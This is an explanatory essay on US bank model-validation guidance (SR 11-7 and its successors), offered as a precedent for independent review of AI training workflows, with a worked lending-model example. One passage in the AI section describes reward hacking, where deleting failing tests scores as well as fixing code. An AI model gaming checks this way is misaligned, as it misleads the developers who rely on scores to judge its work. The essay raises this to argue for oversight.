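# Independent validation of bank models as a precedent for AI training workflows

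## Bank models, the people who build them and the people who check them

Banks use quantitative models to decide which applicants receive loans, to value securities and to estimate how much a trading desk could lose. A faulty model can cost a bank a lot of money, and the people who built it are badly placed to find the fault. US bank supervisors have therefore advised banks since at least 2000 to have other people check their models. This checking is called model validation, and the people who do it are called validators. The best-known version of the advice is *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which also supervises many banks. Bankers call it by its reference number, SR 11-7. It consisted of a five-page letter and a longer attached document, and both remained in force until April 2026.

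AI developers now have a similar problem. Their researchers keep changing the code and data used to build new systems, and often the same researchers judge whether a change helped.

### What a bank model is

The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), contains the definition of a model that US banks used for fifteen years. The OCC is the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to input data to produce quantitative estimates. A spreadsheet that only adds up a column is not a model under this definition, but a method whose inputs are entirely expert opinion can be, provided its output is quantitative. A model has three parts: one brings in data and assumptions, one does the calculation, and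 one turns the result into a report that people can use.

To estimate the risk of a loan, a bank collects records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and fits a statistical formula that relates these to whether each borrower repaid. For a new applicant, the formula gives a chance of default, say 3%. If the bank expects to lose 40% of the loan when a borrower defaults, its expected loss on a $200,000 loan is 0.03 × 0.40 × $200,000, or $2,400, and it can set the interest rate accordingly or turn the applicant down. In material for a workshop on such models, the OCC (2006) said that banks had long used them for single lending decisions and were starting to use them to measure the risk of whole loan portfolios and to calculate regulatory capital, the shareholders' money that rules require a bank to hold against losses. An error in a model used for these newer purposes affects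 far more than one loan.

The second example is the price of a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Suppose a bank sells a customer the right to buy a share for $100 in a year's time, when the share trades at $100 today. Ignoring interest rates and dividends, standard theory puts the value of that right at roughly 0.4 × the share price × the share's yearly volatility (how widely its price swings). At a volatility of 20% that is about $8.00; at 18% it is about $7.20. Nobody can observe next year's volatility, so the bank has to estimate it from market prices or its own research. A bank that has sold a million of these contracts and lowers its estimate from 20% to 18% appears to owe $800,000 less, although nothing has happened in the market. As early as 2000, the OCC warned national banks in its bulletin *Model Validation* that modest changes to volatility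 assumptions can hide trading losses or breaches of risk limits, and that senior managers will generally not notice.

Trading-loss models, the third example, estimate how much a portfolio might lose over a short period. The usual measure is value-at-risk. If a desk has a one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at the 99% level, the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. The figure does not show how large those losses could be. According to the OCC, decision makers often mistook such estimates for the worst case.

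### The quants, and why somebody else should check their work

Quantitative researchers, or quants, build these models. They usually have training in mathematics, statistics, physics or economics. Much of their work is judgement, because they have to choose which past borrowers to include, which theory to apply and which approximations are good enough. Two able quants with the same data can produce different models and defend both. The OCC conceded in 2000 that the choice of theory was partly an art.

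That room for judgement also leaves room for bias. A quant who has spent months on a model knows the reason for every choice in it, has probably run the tests that seemed worth running, and may have a bonus or reputation that depends on its adoption. The Federal Reserve and OCC concluded that a model's developer is an important source of information about it but cannot be the only one, or an objective one. They were also wary of relying on the people who use models. A trader or lending manager will complain about a model that makes the business look bad but tends to leave alone one that makes it look good. Users may also decide that a model is safe just because the decisions they based on it have turned out well so far.

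The agencies based these observations on their experience of supervising banks and cited no measurement of how much quants overrate their own work. The case for independent review doesn't really need such a measurement, because even if most quants are scrupulous, a bank's managers cannot easily tell which ones are, and large sums are at stake.

### Wrong models and misused models

Model risk is the harm that can result when a bank bases decisions on a wrong or misused model. The Federal Reserve and OCC distinguished between error and misuse, and the distinction greatly affects what a validator has to do.

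A model can be wrong because its theory doesn't fit, its data contain errors, or a programmer made a mistake in the code. A sound model can also do harm if the bank applies it where it doesn't belong. Suppose quants fit a default model to salaried homeowners in one region, and the bank then expands and uses it to score self-employed applicants elsewhere. The estimates may be worthless even though the code has no bugs. This can also happen without anyone deciding to use the model differently. If the bank relaxes its lending standards and leaves the formula alone, the model is still fitted to the bank's earlier customers.

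Mark Levonian, the OCC's chief economist at the time of the 2011 guidance, thought that misuse was the more common problem. The agency's press release (OCC, 2011) quoted him comparing models to cars, where the driver causes most of the accidents, and attributing many of the model troubles of the preceding years to improper use or weak internal governance. This was one official's judgement, and the release gave no count to support it. In 2000 the OCC had reported several cases in which reliance on bad estimates, or too broad a reading of good ones, had seriously hurt a bank, and many more in which only luck had prevented large losses. It named no bank and gave no figures.

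Somebody who reads the code line by line may catch errors in a model but will miss misuse entirely. To catch misuse, a validator has to know the business well enough to ask what the model is for and who is now using it, which is why the agencies wanted validators to be familiar with the line of business as well as the mathematics.

### Owners, validators and auditors

Banks usually divide the work among three groups of staff, an arrangement known in the industry as the three lines of defence.

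A model's owner works in the business unit that uses it, such as the mortgage department for the default model, and answers for the model's use and performance. The owner must make sure the model is validated, tell the checkers promptly when it is new or has changed, and give them the information they need. The quants may work in the same department or in a central modelling team.

The validators sit in a separate risk function. They examine the model, record its defects and follow up on the repairs. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted the risk function to have the authority to restrict a model's use, so that the business could not ignore its findings. The risk function could also let a business use a model before validation was complete, but only temporarily and under controls such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on what the model could do until then. The agencies did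 not require a particular organisational structure. They accepted that developers and users might be best placed to do some of the testing, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work.

Internal audit, the department that reviews a bank's controls on behalf of its board, assesses the validation process without validating the models again. Auditors check whether validations happened on schedule, whether the bank's inventory of models is complete, and whether the validators have the right incentives to report bad news. An auditor who has helped with a validation should stay out of the assessment of the whole system. The OCC had already asked auditors in 2000 to verify that no model went into use without the validators' formal approval. It recognised that small banks might not have enough staff for any of this, and asked their senior managers to approve the important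 models themselves.

### Guidance, and how examiners gave it force

The bank employs all three groups. Examiners, by contrast, work for the federal agency that supervises the bank: the OCC for national banks, the Federal Reserve for bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for most other state-chartered banks.

These agencies published supervisory guidance on models. Such guidance describes what a supervisor regards as sound practice but, unlike a law or regulation, does not bind banks. The OCC issued the first relevant document on 30 May 2000. It was nine pages long and dealt mainly with validation, though it already called for independent review, documentation and control over who could change the code. On 4 April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced it with joint guidance. The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk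 Management* (2011), the bulletin that sent the new text to national banks, described validation as still the core of a broader scope that also covered how banks develop, use and govern models. The central principle of the new guidance was effective challenge, meaning criticism from informed people who can get a model changed.

Six years later, the FDIC's *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017) extended the same text to the banks the FDIC supervised, generally those with at least $1 billion in assets. Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz (2017) reported in *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* that the agency had already been applying the guidance to its larger banks for some time. (Levonian had by then moved to Promontory, a firm that advised banks on regulation.) On 17 April 2026 all three agencies withdrew the old text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance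 on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it, with a narrower definition of a model and a focus on banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Banks built whole departments around guidance that doesn't bind anyone, in large part because the agencies have a separate power. Federal law lets them act against "unsafe or unsound" banking practices, a phrase the statute does not define, by ordering a bank to stop or by fining it. In its 2000 bulletin the OCC wrote that managing a bank's risks with unvalidated models was potentially such a practice. Examiners could also act without a formal order. They routinely used a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that went to the bank's board and that managers were expected to act on.

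Examiners also had expert help and detailed procedures. In 2006 John Dugan, then head of the OCC, described them as working in partnership with the agency's quantitative experts, although the OCC (2006) left the final judgement to the examiner. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners, had about fifty pages of examination procedures, including a questionnaire of nearly twenty pages on internal controls. The Arizona Banker (2016), a trade magazine, reported that banks had created or enlarged their model risk groups after 2011 but that their validations still failed examinations.

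Banks objected to being marked down for departing from guidance that was formally optional. In November 2018 the agencies received a petition for a binding rule on the use of guidance, and in April 2021 the Federal Reserve adopted one. *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) stopped examiners from issuing a matter requiring attention merely because a bank had departed from guidance, though they could still cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. An examiner who found an unvalidated model could therefore still object, but had to explain how the model might damage the bank. Two public interest groups opposed the rule, objecting in part that banks would take it as permission to ignore guidance.

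The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a joint rule with the FDIC, added a further restriction in August 2026. From 2 November 2026, examiners at the two agencies may issue such a finding only for a breach of banking law, or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. Critics argued that weak policies and procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that the critics had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match supervisors' experience. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Because a missing validation report is a defect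 of process, examiners will find it harder to act on one before it creates a financial risk.

### The AI training workflow

In AI, by contrast, a "model" is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that produces text, code or other output. Its training workflow is the steps, code, data and settings a developer uses to produce it. For a language model, the first big step is pretraining. The program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and the training software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Researchers choose the data mixture, meaning the proportions of web pages, computer code, scientific papers and other text in the collection. They record this and other choices, such as the size of the program and the length of the run, in a configuration, a file of settings that the software reads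 when it starts. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the parameters at that moment, which researchers can test, go back to or use as the starting point for something new.

Later steps often include reinforcement learning, in which the AI model attempts tasks, software called the reward code scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The reward code in effect defines success. If the task is to repair a faulty program and the reward code checks only that all the program's tests pass, deleting the failing tests earns the same score as repairing the fault, and training encourages both. A researcher can introduce a flaw like this with a few lines of code, and it may not show until the developer has a finished system.

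The AI researcher's position is close to the quant's. The same person may choose the data, write the scoring, run the comparison and report that the new version is better. The bank remedy would be to give some of that work to people with no stake in the answer. But a bank may run one lending model for years, whereas AI research depends on trying many changes quickly and discarding most of them. Validation that is reasonable for the lending model could halt a research team if every experiment had to go through it. No US bank supervisor's guidance covers a developer's training runs, and the 2026 text excludes generative AI even when a bank uses it, so developers would be adopting the banks' methods without examiners to check how they apply them. Can somebody independent check researchers' changes to a training workflow without stopping the research?

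## What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The document attached to SR 11-7 is 21 pages long and contains no formulas or numerical accuracy standards. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote it for banks of very different sizes, so they described the results they wanted more often than the procedures for getting them.

### Effective challenge

Most of the document follows from the principle of effective challenge. The agencies defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". Under this definition, a validator who writes an excellent report that nobody acts on has not provided effective challenge. The agencies thought effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. In *Op Risk Squared*, a speech to specialists in operational risk (losses from failed systems and processes),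 Levonian (2012) described the job as poking at a model to see if it breaks. He said, without giving cases or counts, that when challenge is ineffective, one of the three conditions is generally missing.

Suppose the validator of a mortgage default model works for the head of mortgage lending, whose bonus depends on loan volume. The validator suspects that the model underestimates losses on self-employed borrowers. Pressing the point would reduce lending and annoy the person who sets the validator's pay, so the validator softens the report or never runs the test that might confirm the suspicion. To counter such incentives, the agencies asked banks to separate validators from developers, tie validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews, and build a culture that welcomes questions. Levonian warned against underestimating culture, because good controls have trouble overcoming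 a bad one.

The agencies wanted validators to have technical knowledge and modelling skills of their own. A validator with good incentives but too little skill can confirm that the documents are complete and the arithmetic is correct, but may not notice that the developers fitted the model only to applicants the bank had accepted, who are likely to be safer than those it turned away.

A validator without influence can find a flaw and explain it clearly while the lending department goes on using the model. The agencies wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings, and wanted the validators' boss to have enough standing to get defects fixed. They also suggested judging a validation team's influence by looking for a pattern of cases in which the bank changed a model, or the way it used one, because of validation.

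An examiner can ask to see the cases where validation changed a model, which makes this one of the most concrete tests in the document, but it isn't conclusive. A short list may mean that nobody listens to the validators, or that the quants build good models and fix problems before the formal report, and a long list may consist of trivial edits. Even so, if a validation team had reviewed hundreds of models over several years without causing a change to any of them, the bank would need to explain why.

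### How independent a validator had to be

The agencies wanted validation to have "a degree of independence" from a model's development and use. Validators should generally be people who are not responsible for either and have no stake in whether the model is found valid. The agencies valued independence because it improves incentives, not as "an end in itself", and they thought a bank might have other ways to keep its reviewers objective. Separate reporting lines could support independence, but the agencies said it should be judged by actions and outcomes. Relevant evidence included the clarity of the documentation, the problems that objective reviewers had raised and what managers had done about them.

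Levonian told his audience that independence was a "can," not a "must," and that a bank did not have to create a separate validation group. He said the OCC often found developers best placed to do much of the validation work. They tend to know the model and have the influence to get it changed, but some have weaker incentives to find fault with it, so the bank also needs someone else to challenge it.

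In the mortgage example, the quants might test how the model behaves when house prices fall and hand over the results. The agencies insisted on an independent reviewer in such cases. The reviewer would consider whether those were the right tests and run some that the quants had left out, rather than just read their report and agree with it. Eleven years earlier, the OCC (2000) had said in a press release about its first bulletin on the subject that validation must be independent from model construction when feasible.

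Validators' competence can make it harder to keep them independent. In its 2021 handbook for examiners, the OCC noted that the people who lead development and those who lead validation typically have very similar, highly technical skills. They tend to consult each other informally, which the OCC thought could jeopardise the separation between them. A bank with only a few people who understand an exotic derivative can hardly stop them from talking, and probably shouldn't, since an informal question may catch an error months before a formal validation would.

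The handbook also dealt with banks where developers and validators report to the same manager. One example it gave of an extra control was a committee that votes on disputes between the two groups, with the shared manager typically not voting. The committee helps once someone has raised a dispute, but it doesn't help when a validator stays silent out of worry about their next appraisal.

### Conceptual soundness

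The agencies defined validation as work intended to verify that models perform as expected, in line with their design objectives and business uses. They divided it into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. All three apply to the whole model, from the incoming data to the final report.

Evaluating conceptual soundness means asking whether a model's design makes sense. The validator reads the developers' evidence for their choice of theory, data and variables, compares the design with alternatives, and does more testing where there is too little evidence. For a model that predicts loan defaults, one of the main questions is whether the borrowers in the data resemble next year's applicants. Expert judgement needs the same scrutiny. If a lending manager has used personal judgement to adjust the model's output, the validator should ask whether the adjustment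 was systematic and whether anyone recorded the reason for it.

Much of the extra testing is sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes an input slightly and watches the output. If raising an applicant's income from $60,000 to $61,000 moves the estimated chance of default from 3.0% to 2.9%, the change is reasonable, but a jump to 6% would mean something is wrong. The agencies also advised testing extreme values to find where the model stops working, and changing several inputs at once, because a model may give reasonable outputs when each input changes alone and strange ones when they change together. They expected managers to plan how to respond to the results, for example by changing the model, limiting its use or relying on it less.

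A validator can do all this before the bank uses the model to make any decisions. The agencies wanted validators to review the developers' evidence at that point, and again whenever the model changed materially.

### Ongoing monitoring

Monitoring begins when the model goes into use. It is meant to confirm that the bank has implemented the model properly and is using it as intended, and that the bank's customers, products and markets still match the model's assumptions.

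Part of this is process verification, which means checking inputs, code and reports. A sound model of loan defaults can still produce wrong estimates if another system starts sending it monthly income instead of annual income. Another part is benchmarking, which compares the model's results with those of a different model or data source. A bank can compare its default estimates with an outside vendor's, or check a fast pricing model against a more accurate one that is too slow to run every day. When the two disagree, the bank should investigate, although the benchmark may be the one that is wrong. The agencies also warned against taking too much comfort from agreement, because two models can agree when they share a mistaken assumption.

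Monitoring also covers overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or alter the model's answer. If loan officers kept overruling the default model, the agencies saw that as a sign that it might need rebuilding, especially if the officers' decisions turned out better than the model's. Overrides are easy to collect as evidence because staff produce them in their daily work, but the bank has to record the reasons.

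### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares a model's results with what actually happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which the agencies defined fairly strictly. The outcomes must come from a period that the developers did not use to build the model, and the comparison must match the model's horizon, so one-year forecasts are compared with one-year results. Developers often set aside part of their original data to test the model. The agencies considered this an important part of development but no substitute for back-testing, presumably because data from the same years reflect the same economic conditions.

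Suppose a default model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank should expect about 300 defaults. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be the square root of 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 17, so chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 266 or more than 334. A result of 320 would be no cause for concern, but 450 would call for an investigation. In reality, a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the range that chance can explain is wider. The validator has to decide whether the developers left out an important factor, specified the model badly in some other way, or had bad luck. The agencies acknowledged that back-testing does not always give a clear answer.

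Losses should exceed a 99% value-at-risk figure on two or three days a year. If those days all fall in the same week, the count is right but the model is probably responding too slowly to a change in the market. The agencies therefore told banks to look for clusters as well as count the days, and to check other points in the forecast distribution.

Back-testing works least well for rare events, which are often the ones a bank most needs to know about. Levonian gave the example of operational-loss models, which need a formula for how much losses in different parts of a bank tend to occur together. The common formulas give similar results for ordinary losses and differ mainly at the extremes, where there are few outcomes to compare them with. He suggested comparing several models instead. Back-testing is also hard when outcomes are slow, since it may take many years to learn whether a model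 of long-term mortgages was right. The agencies asked banks to use early-warning measures in the meantime and still do the full back-test later.

### Controlling changes to the code

The guidance covers changes to a model's code in one sentence, in the passage on process verification. The Federal Reserve and OCC called for rigorous quality and change control to ensure that the code is correct, that only approved parties can alter it, and that the bank keeps an auditable log of every change.

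Validation depends on a log of changes to the model, because a validator approves a particular version. If a developer can later edit the code without leaving a record, the bank cannot tell whether the model it is using is the one the validator approved. The log also helps managers explain changes in a model's results. If a trading desk's estimated loss falls from $50 million to $40 million overnight, they need to know whether the market became calmer or somebody changed the calculation. Without a log, they may have to rely on the memory of the person who made the change.

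The 2011 sentence on code changes was less strict than its counterpart from 2000, when the OCC wanted developers and users to be able to change code only after an independent party had reviewed and approved the change. In 2011 the agencies restricted who could make changes but did not, in that sentence, require a second person to review each one. A bank could have approved the model's own developers to make changes and relied on the log to reveal any problems afterwards.

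The agencies singled out spreadsheets and other tools that staff build for themselves as particularly prone to model risk, but set no special rule for them. A spreadsheet often sits on one employee's computer, where a typing mistake can replace a formula with a number and leave no record. The OCC later told examiners to expect change control over the algorithms, formulas, software and IT systems that implement a model, even when the bank did not classify them as models.

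### Which changes needed validation

Change control records changes to a model but doesn't establish whether the altered model is any good. The checks the agencies expected depended on the kind of change. Banks routinely recalibrate models by refitting the same formula to newer data. When poor results prompted an adjustment or recalibration, the agencies called for conservatism and an independent review. If a bank materially changed a model's structure or technique, or completely redeveloped it, they expected validation of appropriate range and rigour before the bank used the new version.

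To test an adjusted model, the agencies recommended running it in parallel with the original and comparing both sets of forecasts with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more work before replacing the original. This approach requires evidence that the change is an improvement, which guards against the common assumption that a newer model fitted to more data must be better.

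Because even an unaltered model can go wrong, the agencies asked banks to review every model at least once a year to check whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was still sufficient. The review could be brief and simply affirm the earlier work. The agencies also called it good practice to fully revalidate every model at a fixed interval, and let each bank choose the interval. The Federal Reserve and OCC dropped both the yearly review and the change-control sentence from the 2026 text.

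### Using a model with known defects

If validation found significant deficiencies, the agencies wanted the bank either not to use the model or to use it only "under very tight constraints" until it had fixed them. If the defects were too deep to repair, the bank should reject the model. When a lack of data made proper validation impossible, as it might for a loan product that nobody had sold before, the bank had to document the gap, tell the model's users and senior managers, and add compensating controls. The Federal Reserve's covering letter listed some possible controls, including adjusting the model's output, restricting its use and relying on other models as well. For example, a bank launching a new kind of loan might cap the total it lends using the model and have an experienced officer check a sample of the decisions.

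Staff in the risk function could grant temporary exceptions from the usual validation, so banks had to keep track of them. The OCC suggested in its handbook that reports on model risk might list models with temporary exemptions, models in use without validation, and overdue validations. Directors could then see when a temporary exemption had lasted through several reports and ask about it.

Banks also deal with doubtful models by adding a safety margin. The agencies accepted this as prudent in general, but were wary of banks doing it instead of fixing the model. For example, the model in the previous section gave a loan a 3% chance of default and an expected loss of $2,400. Adding 20% raises the expected loss to $2,880. If the true chance of default is 5%, the expected loss is $4,000, and the margin covers less than a third of the error. The agencies wanted banks to define and measure any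 conservatism they claimed.

### Inventory and documentation

The guidance asked each bank to put someone in charge of an inventory of all its models, including those under development and those recently retired. For each model, the agencies suggested recording its purpose, any limits on its use, its inputs, the date of its last update, exceptions to policy, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. The inputs matter because one model often uses another's output. When a bank finds an error in its forecast of house prices, the inventory should show which models of loan default rely on that forecast. The agencies wanted banks to consider such shared weaknesses as well as the risk of each model alone.

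The documentation had to be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions. This is a lower standard than requiring that an outsider be able to rebuild the model and get the same numbers, though a validator would often want that too. The agencies recognised that documentation takes time and that developers who know a model well may see little point in it, so they told banks to give developers incentives to do it properly. Documentation becomes valuable when a developer leaves, or when a validator needs to know why somebody excluded two years of data.

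### Bought-in models and internal audit

Many banks buy models from vendors, which may refuse to show them the code. The agencies still expected banks to validate these models. A bank should obtain the vendor's test results and information about the data behind the model, document any customisation and compare the model's forecasts with its own outcomes. It might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, neither of which requires access to the code. It also needed a contingency plan in case the vendor withdrew the product or went out of business. The OCC added that banks should not take a vendor's validation report at face value. A bank could hire outsiders to validate its models, provided that somebody on its staff could understand and evaluate their work.

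Besides checking the validation schedule and the model inventory, internal auditors were supposed to test whether staff followed the documented procedures for updating models and to report their findings to the board. They also had to evaluate the objectivity, competence and standing of the main validators, which in practice meant asking whether the people who provided the challenge met the three conditions for it.

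### What the agencies left to the banks

The guidance does not define a material change, although the term helps determine which changes need validation. The bank in the previous section cut $800,000 from its apparent liabilities by lowering a volatility estimate. The structure and technique of its pricing model stayed the same, so on a narrow reading of the term the change needed no validation, yet it might have been the most important change of the year in its effect on the accounts. Conversely, rewriting the same model in a faster programming language changes every line of code but, if done properly, leaves the prices the same.

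There were good reasons not to set a numerical threshold. A change that hardly matters for a portfolio of $10 million could be serious for one of $10 billion, and applying a threshold based on the size of a change's effect requires measuring that effect first. The OCC's 2021 handbook did little to clarify which changes were material. It suggested that the inventory record the changes that "management deems to be material", which left the decision to the bank. In one place it advised validating a model after any material change, and in another it advised that such changes "may warrant validation". The OCC (2026) withdrew the handbook along with the guidance.

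The agencies also did not specify who inside the bank should decide whether a change to a model was large. They expected the model's owner to report changes promptly, so the first person to judge a change's size would often have a business reason to call it small. An owner could also split a large change into several small ones, and the agencies gave no rule for adding these up. The yearly review and the periodic full validation offered some protection, but only after the bank had used the changed model for a while. A bank that wanted better protection had to write its own definition of a large change and have someone other than the owner apply it.

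The agencies set no minimum for independence either. They said that people have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are further removed from its development, but did not say whether a colleague from the next team was far enough removed, or whether a validator could move into development the following year and work for the people whose models he had just reviewed. Judging independence by its outcomes spared small banks from creating departments they could not staff. It also made weak independence hard to detect early, because a record of changed models and repaired defects takes years to build up, and a bank can make many decisions with a bad model in that time.

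## How a bank validates a new lending model and a later change to it

The bank in this example and its figures are invented. It makes about 100,000 personal loans a year, averaging $10,000 each, and loses about 60% of a loan when the borrower defaults. The head of personal lending wants a model that estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year, and one of the bank's quants will build it. The bank's steps follow the OCC's 2021 examiners' handbook, with some stricter rules of its own.

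### The inventory entry and the tier

The head of lending becomes the model's owner and writes a statement of purpose. The model will estimate the chance of default on personal loans of up to $25,000 to people who apply at a branch or on the bank's own website. The keeper of the model inventory gives the model an identifier and a version number and marks it as in development. The OCC suggested more than twenty items for an inventory entry, including any judgemental adjustments to the model's output and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid.

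An inventory is only useful if staff list their models in it. ProSight, a US banking association, reviewed practice under the 2011 guidance and found that 62% of institutions ask the whole firm once a year about new models. It also found that most banks use three, four or five risk grades. Staff also have to agree on what counts as a model, and AI has made this harder. In 2022, the Risk Management Association, a professional body for bank risk staff, found that 90% of surveyed banks with AI or machine-learning tools listed them in the model inventory. By 2024 the share had dropped to 66%. An unlisted tool will normally have no risk grade or validation date.

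The grade is called a tier, and it determines how deeply and how often the validators check a model. The OCC said that banks often base it on a model's purpose, complexity, uncertainty, data and links to other models, and on how much money or how many decisions depend on it. The invented bank's risk function puts the new model in Tier 1, the highest of three, because it will guide $1 billion of lending a year and its estimates will feed the model that sets the bank's reserve for loan losses. In the ProSight survey, 88% of banks had high-risk models among those for expected credit losses, the kind used to set that reserve.

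### The evidence package and the rebuild

The quant has records of 400,000 loans from three earlier years and fits a logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes. It multiplies each input, such as income or existing debt, by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a chance:

chance of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), where e is about 2.718.

The quant then assembles an evidence package for the validator. It covers the data, the loans excluded from it, the reason for each input, the alternatives the quant tried, the test results and the known limits. It also includes a monitoring plan, with the thresholds that require action and the reasons for choosing them. The OCC expected a bank's documentation to include all of this, along with a log of changes.

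The validator works in the risk function and has had no part in the project. She goes back to the original loan records, writes her own code to extract the data, and fits the formula again, rather than just reading the package, checking the arithmetic and rerunning the quant's program. The quant's data contain 7,600 defaults, a rate of 1.9%, while hers contain 8,000, a rate of 2.0%. The 400 missing defaults are loans that the collections department had closed and reopened on easier terms when the borrowers stopped paying. The quant's program had counted them as repaid. If the validator had started from the quant's cleaned file, she would have repeated the mistake and reported that the results matched.

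The OCC did not prescribe rebuilding models from raw records, and a bank that did this for every small model would need a much larger staff. The invented bank rebuilds only its Tier 1 models.

The validator also builds a simpler model as a benchmark, using five inputs where the quant's model uses twenty. To compare them, she looks at pairs of past borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, and counts how often each model gave the defaulter the higher chance of default. The quant's model gets 78% of the pairs right and the benchmark gets 76%. She has to judge whether a gain of two percentage points justifies fifteen more inputs, each of which can go wrong.

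This test measures ranking, which the Federal Reserve and OCC distinguished from accuracy. If the quant's model doubled its estimate of every borrower's chance of default, it would still rank them in the same order and score 78%, but its estimates of the bank's losses would be twice as high. A bank can tolerate this error if it uses the model only to pick the safest applicants, but not if it uses the model to set interest rates, so the validator also compares predicted with actual defaults.

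The validator next runs sensitivity tests. In a logistic formula, a change in the score multiplies the odds of default, meaning the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. The weight on debt payments as a share of income is 0.04 for each percentage point. If that share rises from 30% to 40%, the score goes up by 0.4 and the odds multiply by e^0.4, or about 1.49. An applicant with a 2.0% chance of default moves to about 3.0%, which seems reasonable. Then she enters an annual income of $5 million, as a clerk might by mistake, and the estimated chance of default falls almost to zero whatever else is on the form. She asks the quant to cap the income that the model will accept. The OCC's list of things for examiners to look for included caps and floors of this kind.

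She also checks groups of borrowers separately. Only 2,000 of the 400,000 loans went to self-employed people, and 50 of those borrowers defaulted, which is too few to show whether income predicts repayment for them as it does for employees. She and the compliance department look for inputs that might stand in for race or another characteristic that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from using. The quant has left out neighbourhood code, which would be an obvious example.

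### The report and the conditional approval

The validator's report opens with the model's purpose and a summary that the head of lending can follow. It lists four findings:

| Finding | Severity | What the bank does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program counted 400 restructured loans as repaid | High | The quant corrects and refits; the validator reruns her tests | Before release |
| Too few self-employed borrowers in the data | Medium | A loan officer decides every self-employed application | 12 months |
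| All three years of data had low unemployment | Medium | Monthly comparison of missed payments with the forecast | 12 months |
| No recorded reason for excluding loans under $1,000 | Low | The quant writes one | 1 month |

The head of lending objects to the second entry because self-employed applicants will wait longer for an answer. The OCC expected the risk function to report such disagreements to senior managers and the board. Here the dispute goes to a model committee, which sides with the validator.

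The committee approves the model for one year, and only for the uses in the statement of purpose. The approval lapses if the findings with deadlines are still open when the year ends. The OCC did not require an automatic expiry, but the invented bank adopted one because its managers had learned that temporary approvals with no end date tend to stay in place.

### From a notebook to controlled code

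The quant developed the model in a notebook, a file that mixes code, charts and comments and lets its author run the pieces of code in any order. A notebook suits exploration but is a poor basis for lending $1 billion, partly because a result can depend on the order in which someone ran the pieces, and partly because the author can edit the file at any time without telling anyone. A spreadsheet on a quant's own computer has the second problem too.

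The bank's engineers therefore rewrite the model as a program in a shared repository, which stores every version and the name of the person who changed it. Rewriting can introduce errors, so the engineers run 50,000 past applications through both the notebook and the new program. The results differ for 1,100 of them, all from applicants who had never missed a payment and whose data came from the same credit bureau. The notebook's data had a blank for these applicants' "months since last missed payment", but the bureau's live feed supplies a zero. The formula treats the zero as a payment missed this month, so the new program rates some of the safest applicants as very risky.

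The formula and the program are both correct, and a reviewer who only read the code would probably have passed them. To catch problems like the zero, the OCC wanted banks to test data feeds for accuracy and completeness and to run parallel and user tests before putting a model into use.

After the engineers repair the feed, the release team installs the exact version that the validator approved. From then on, the quant can propose changes but cannot install them, and a second quant must review each proposal, which goes beyond the OCC's handbook. Under the handbook, examiners were to check for a detailed history of each model, including versions, reasons for changes, tests and approvals.

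A quant can correct a formula in a personal spreadsheet in a minute. In the repository, the same correction needs a written reason, a reviewer, a test run and a release date, which can frustrate a quant with a deadline. But if someone asks two years later why the model turned down a particular customer, the bank can run the version that made the decision.

Many banks now use software to keep at least the records. RMA's *Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023), which used 2022 data from 53 institutions of varying sizes, found that 65% of firms had an application for managing models from development to retirement. The most common uses were keeping the inventory (87%) and tracking issues (73%). Such an application can store a validation report without controlling any of the model's code, so these figures don't measure how much modelling work quants still do in their own files.

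### A year of defaults

The bank checks early missed payments rather than waiting a year to see whether the model works. In the development data, 0.30% of borrowers had missed two payments within three months. Among the first new loans the figure is 0.42%, above the 0.40% threshold in the monitoring plan. The OCC wrote that comparing new loans with old ones at the same age is a usual part of early-warning analysis. The validator asks the model's owner to explain the higher rate, and he attributes it to a slow winter.

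By the end of the year, the bank has made 100,000 loans with the model. The model predicted that 2,000 of the borrowers (2.0%) would default, but 2,600 (2.6%) did. At $6,000 per default, the bank has lost $15.6 million instead of the expected $12 million.

The simplest test treats each loan as a separate draw with a 2.0% chance of default. The standard error of the default rate, which measures how far it typically strays from 2.0% by chance, is then

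√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100,000) = 0.00044, or about 0.044 percentage points.

The gap is 0.6 points, about 13.5 standard errors. Chance would practically never produce a gap that large. (Borrowers have different chances of default, and allowing for this makes the standard error slightly smaller still.)

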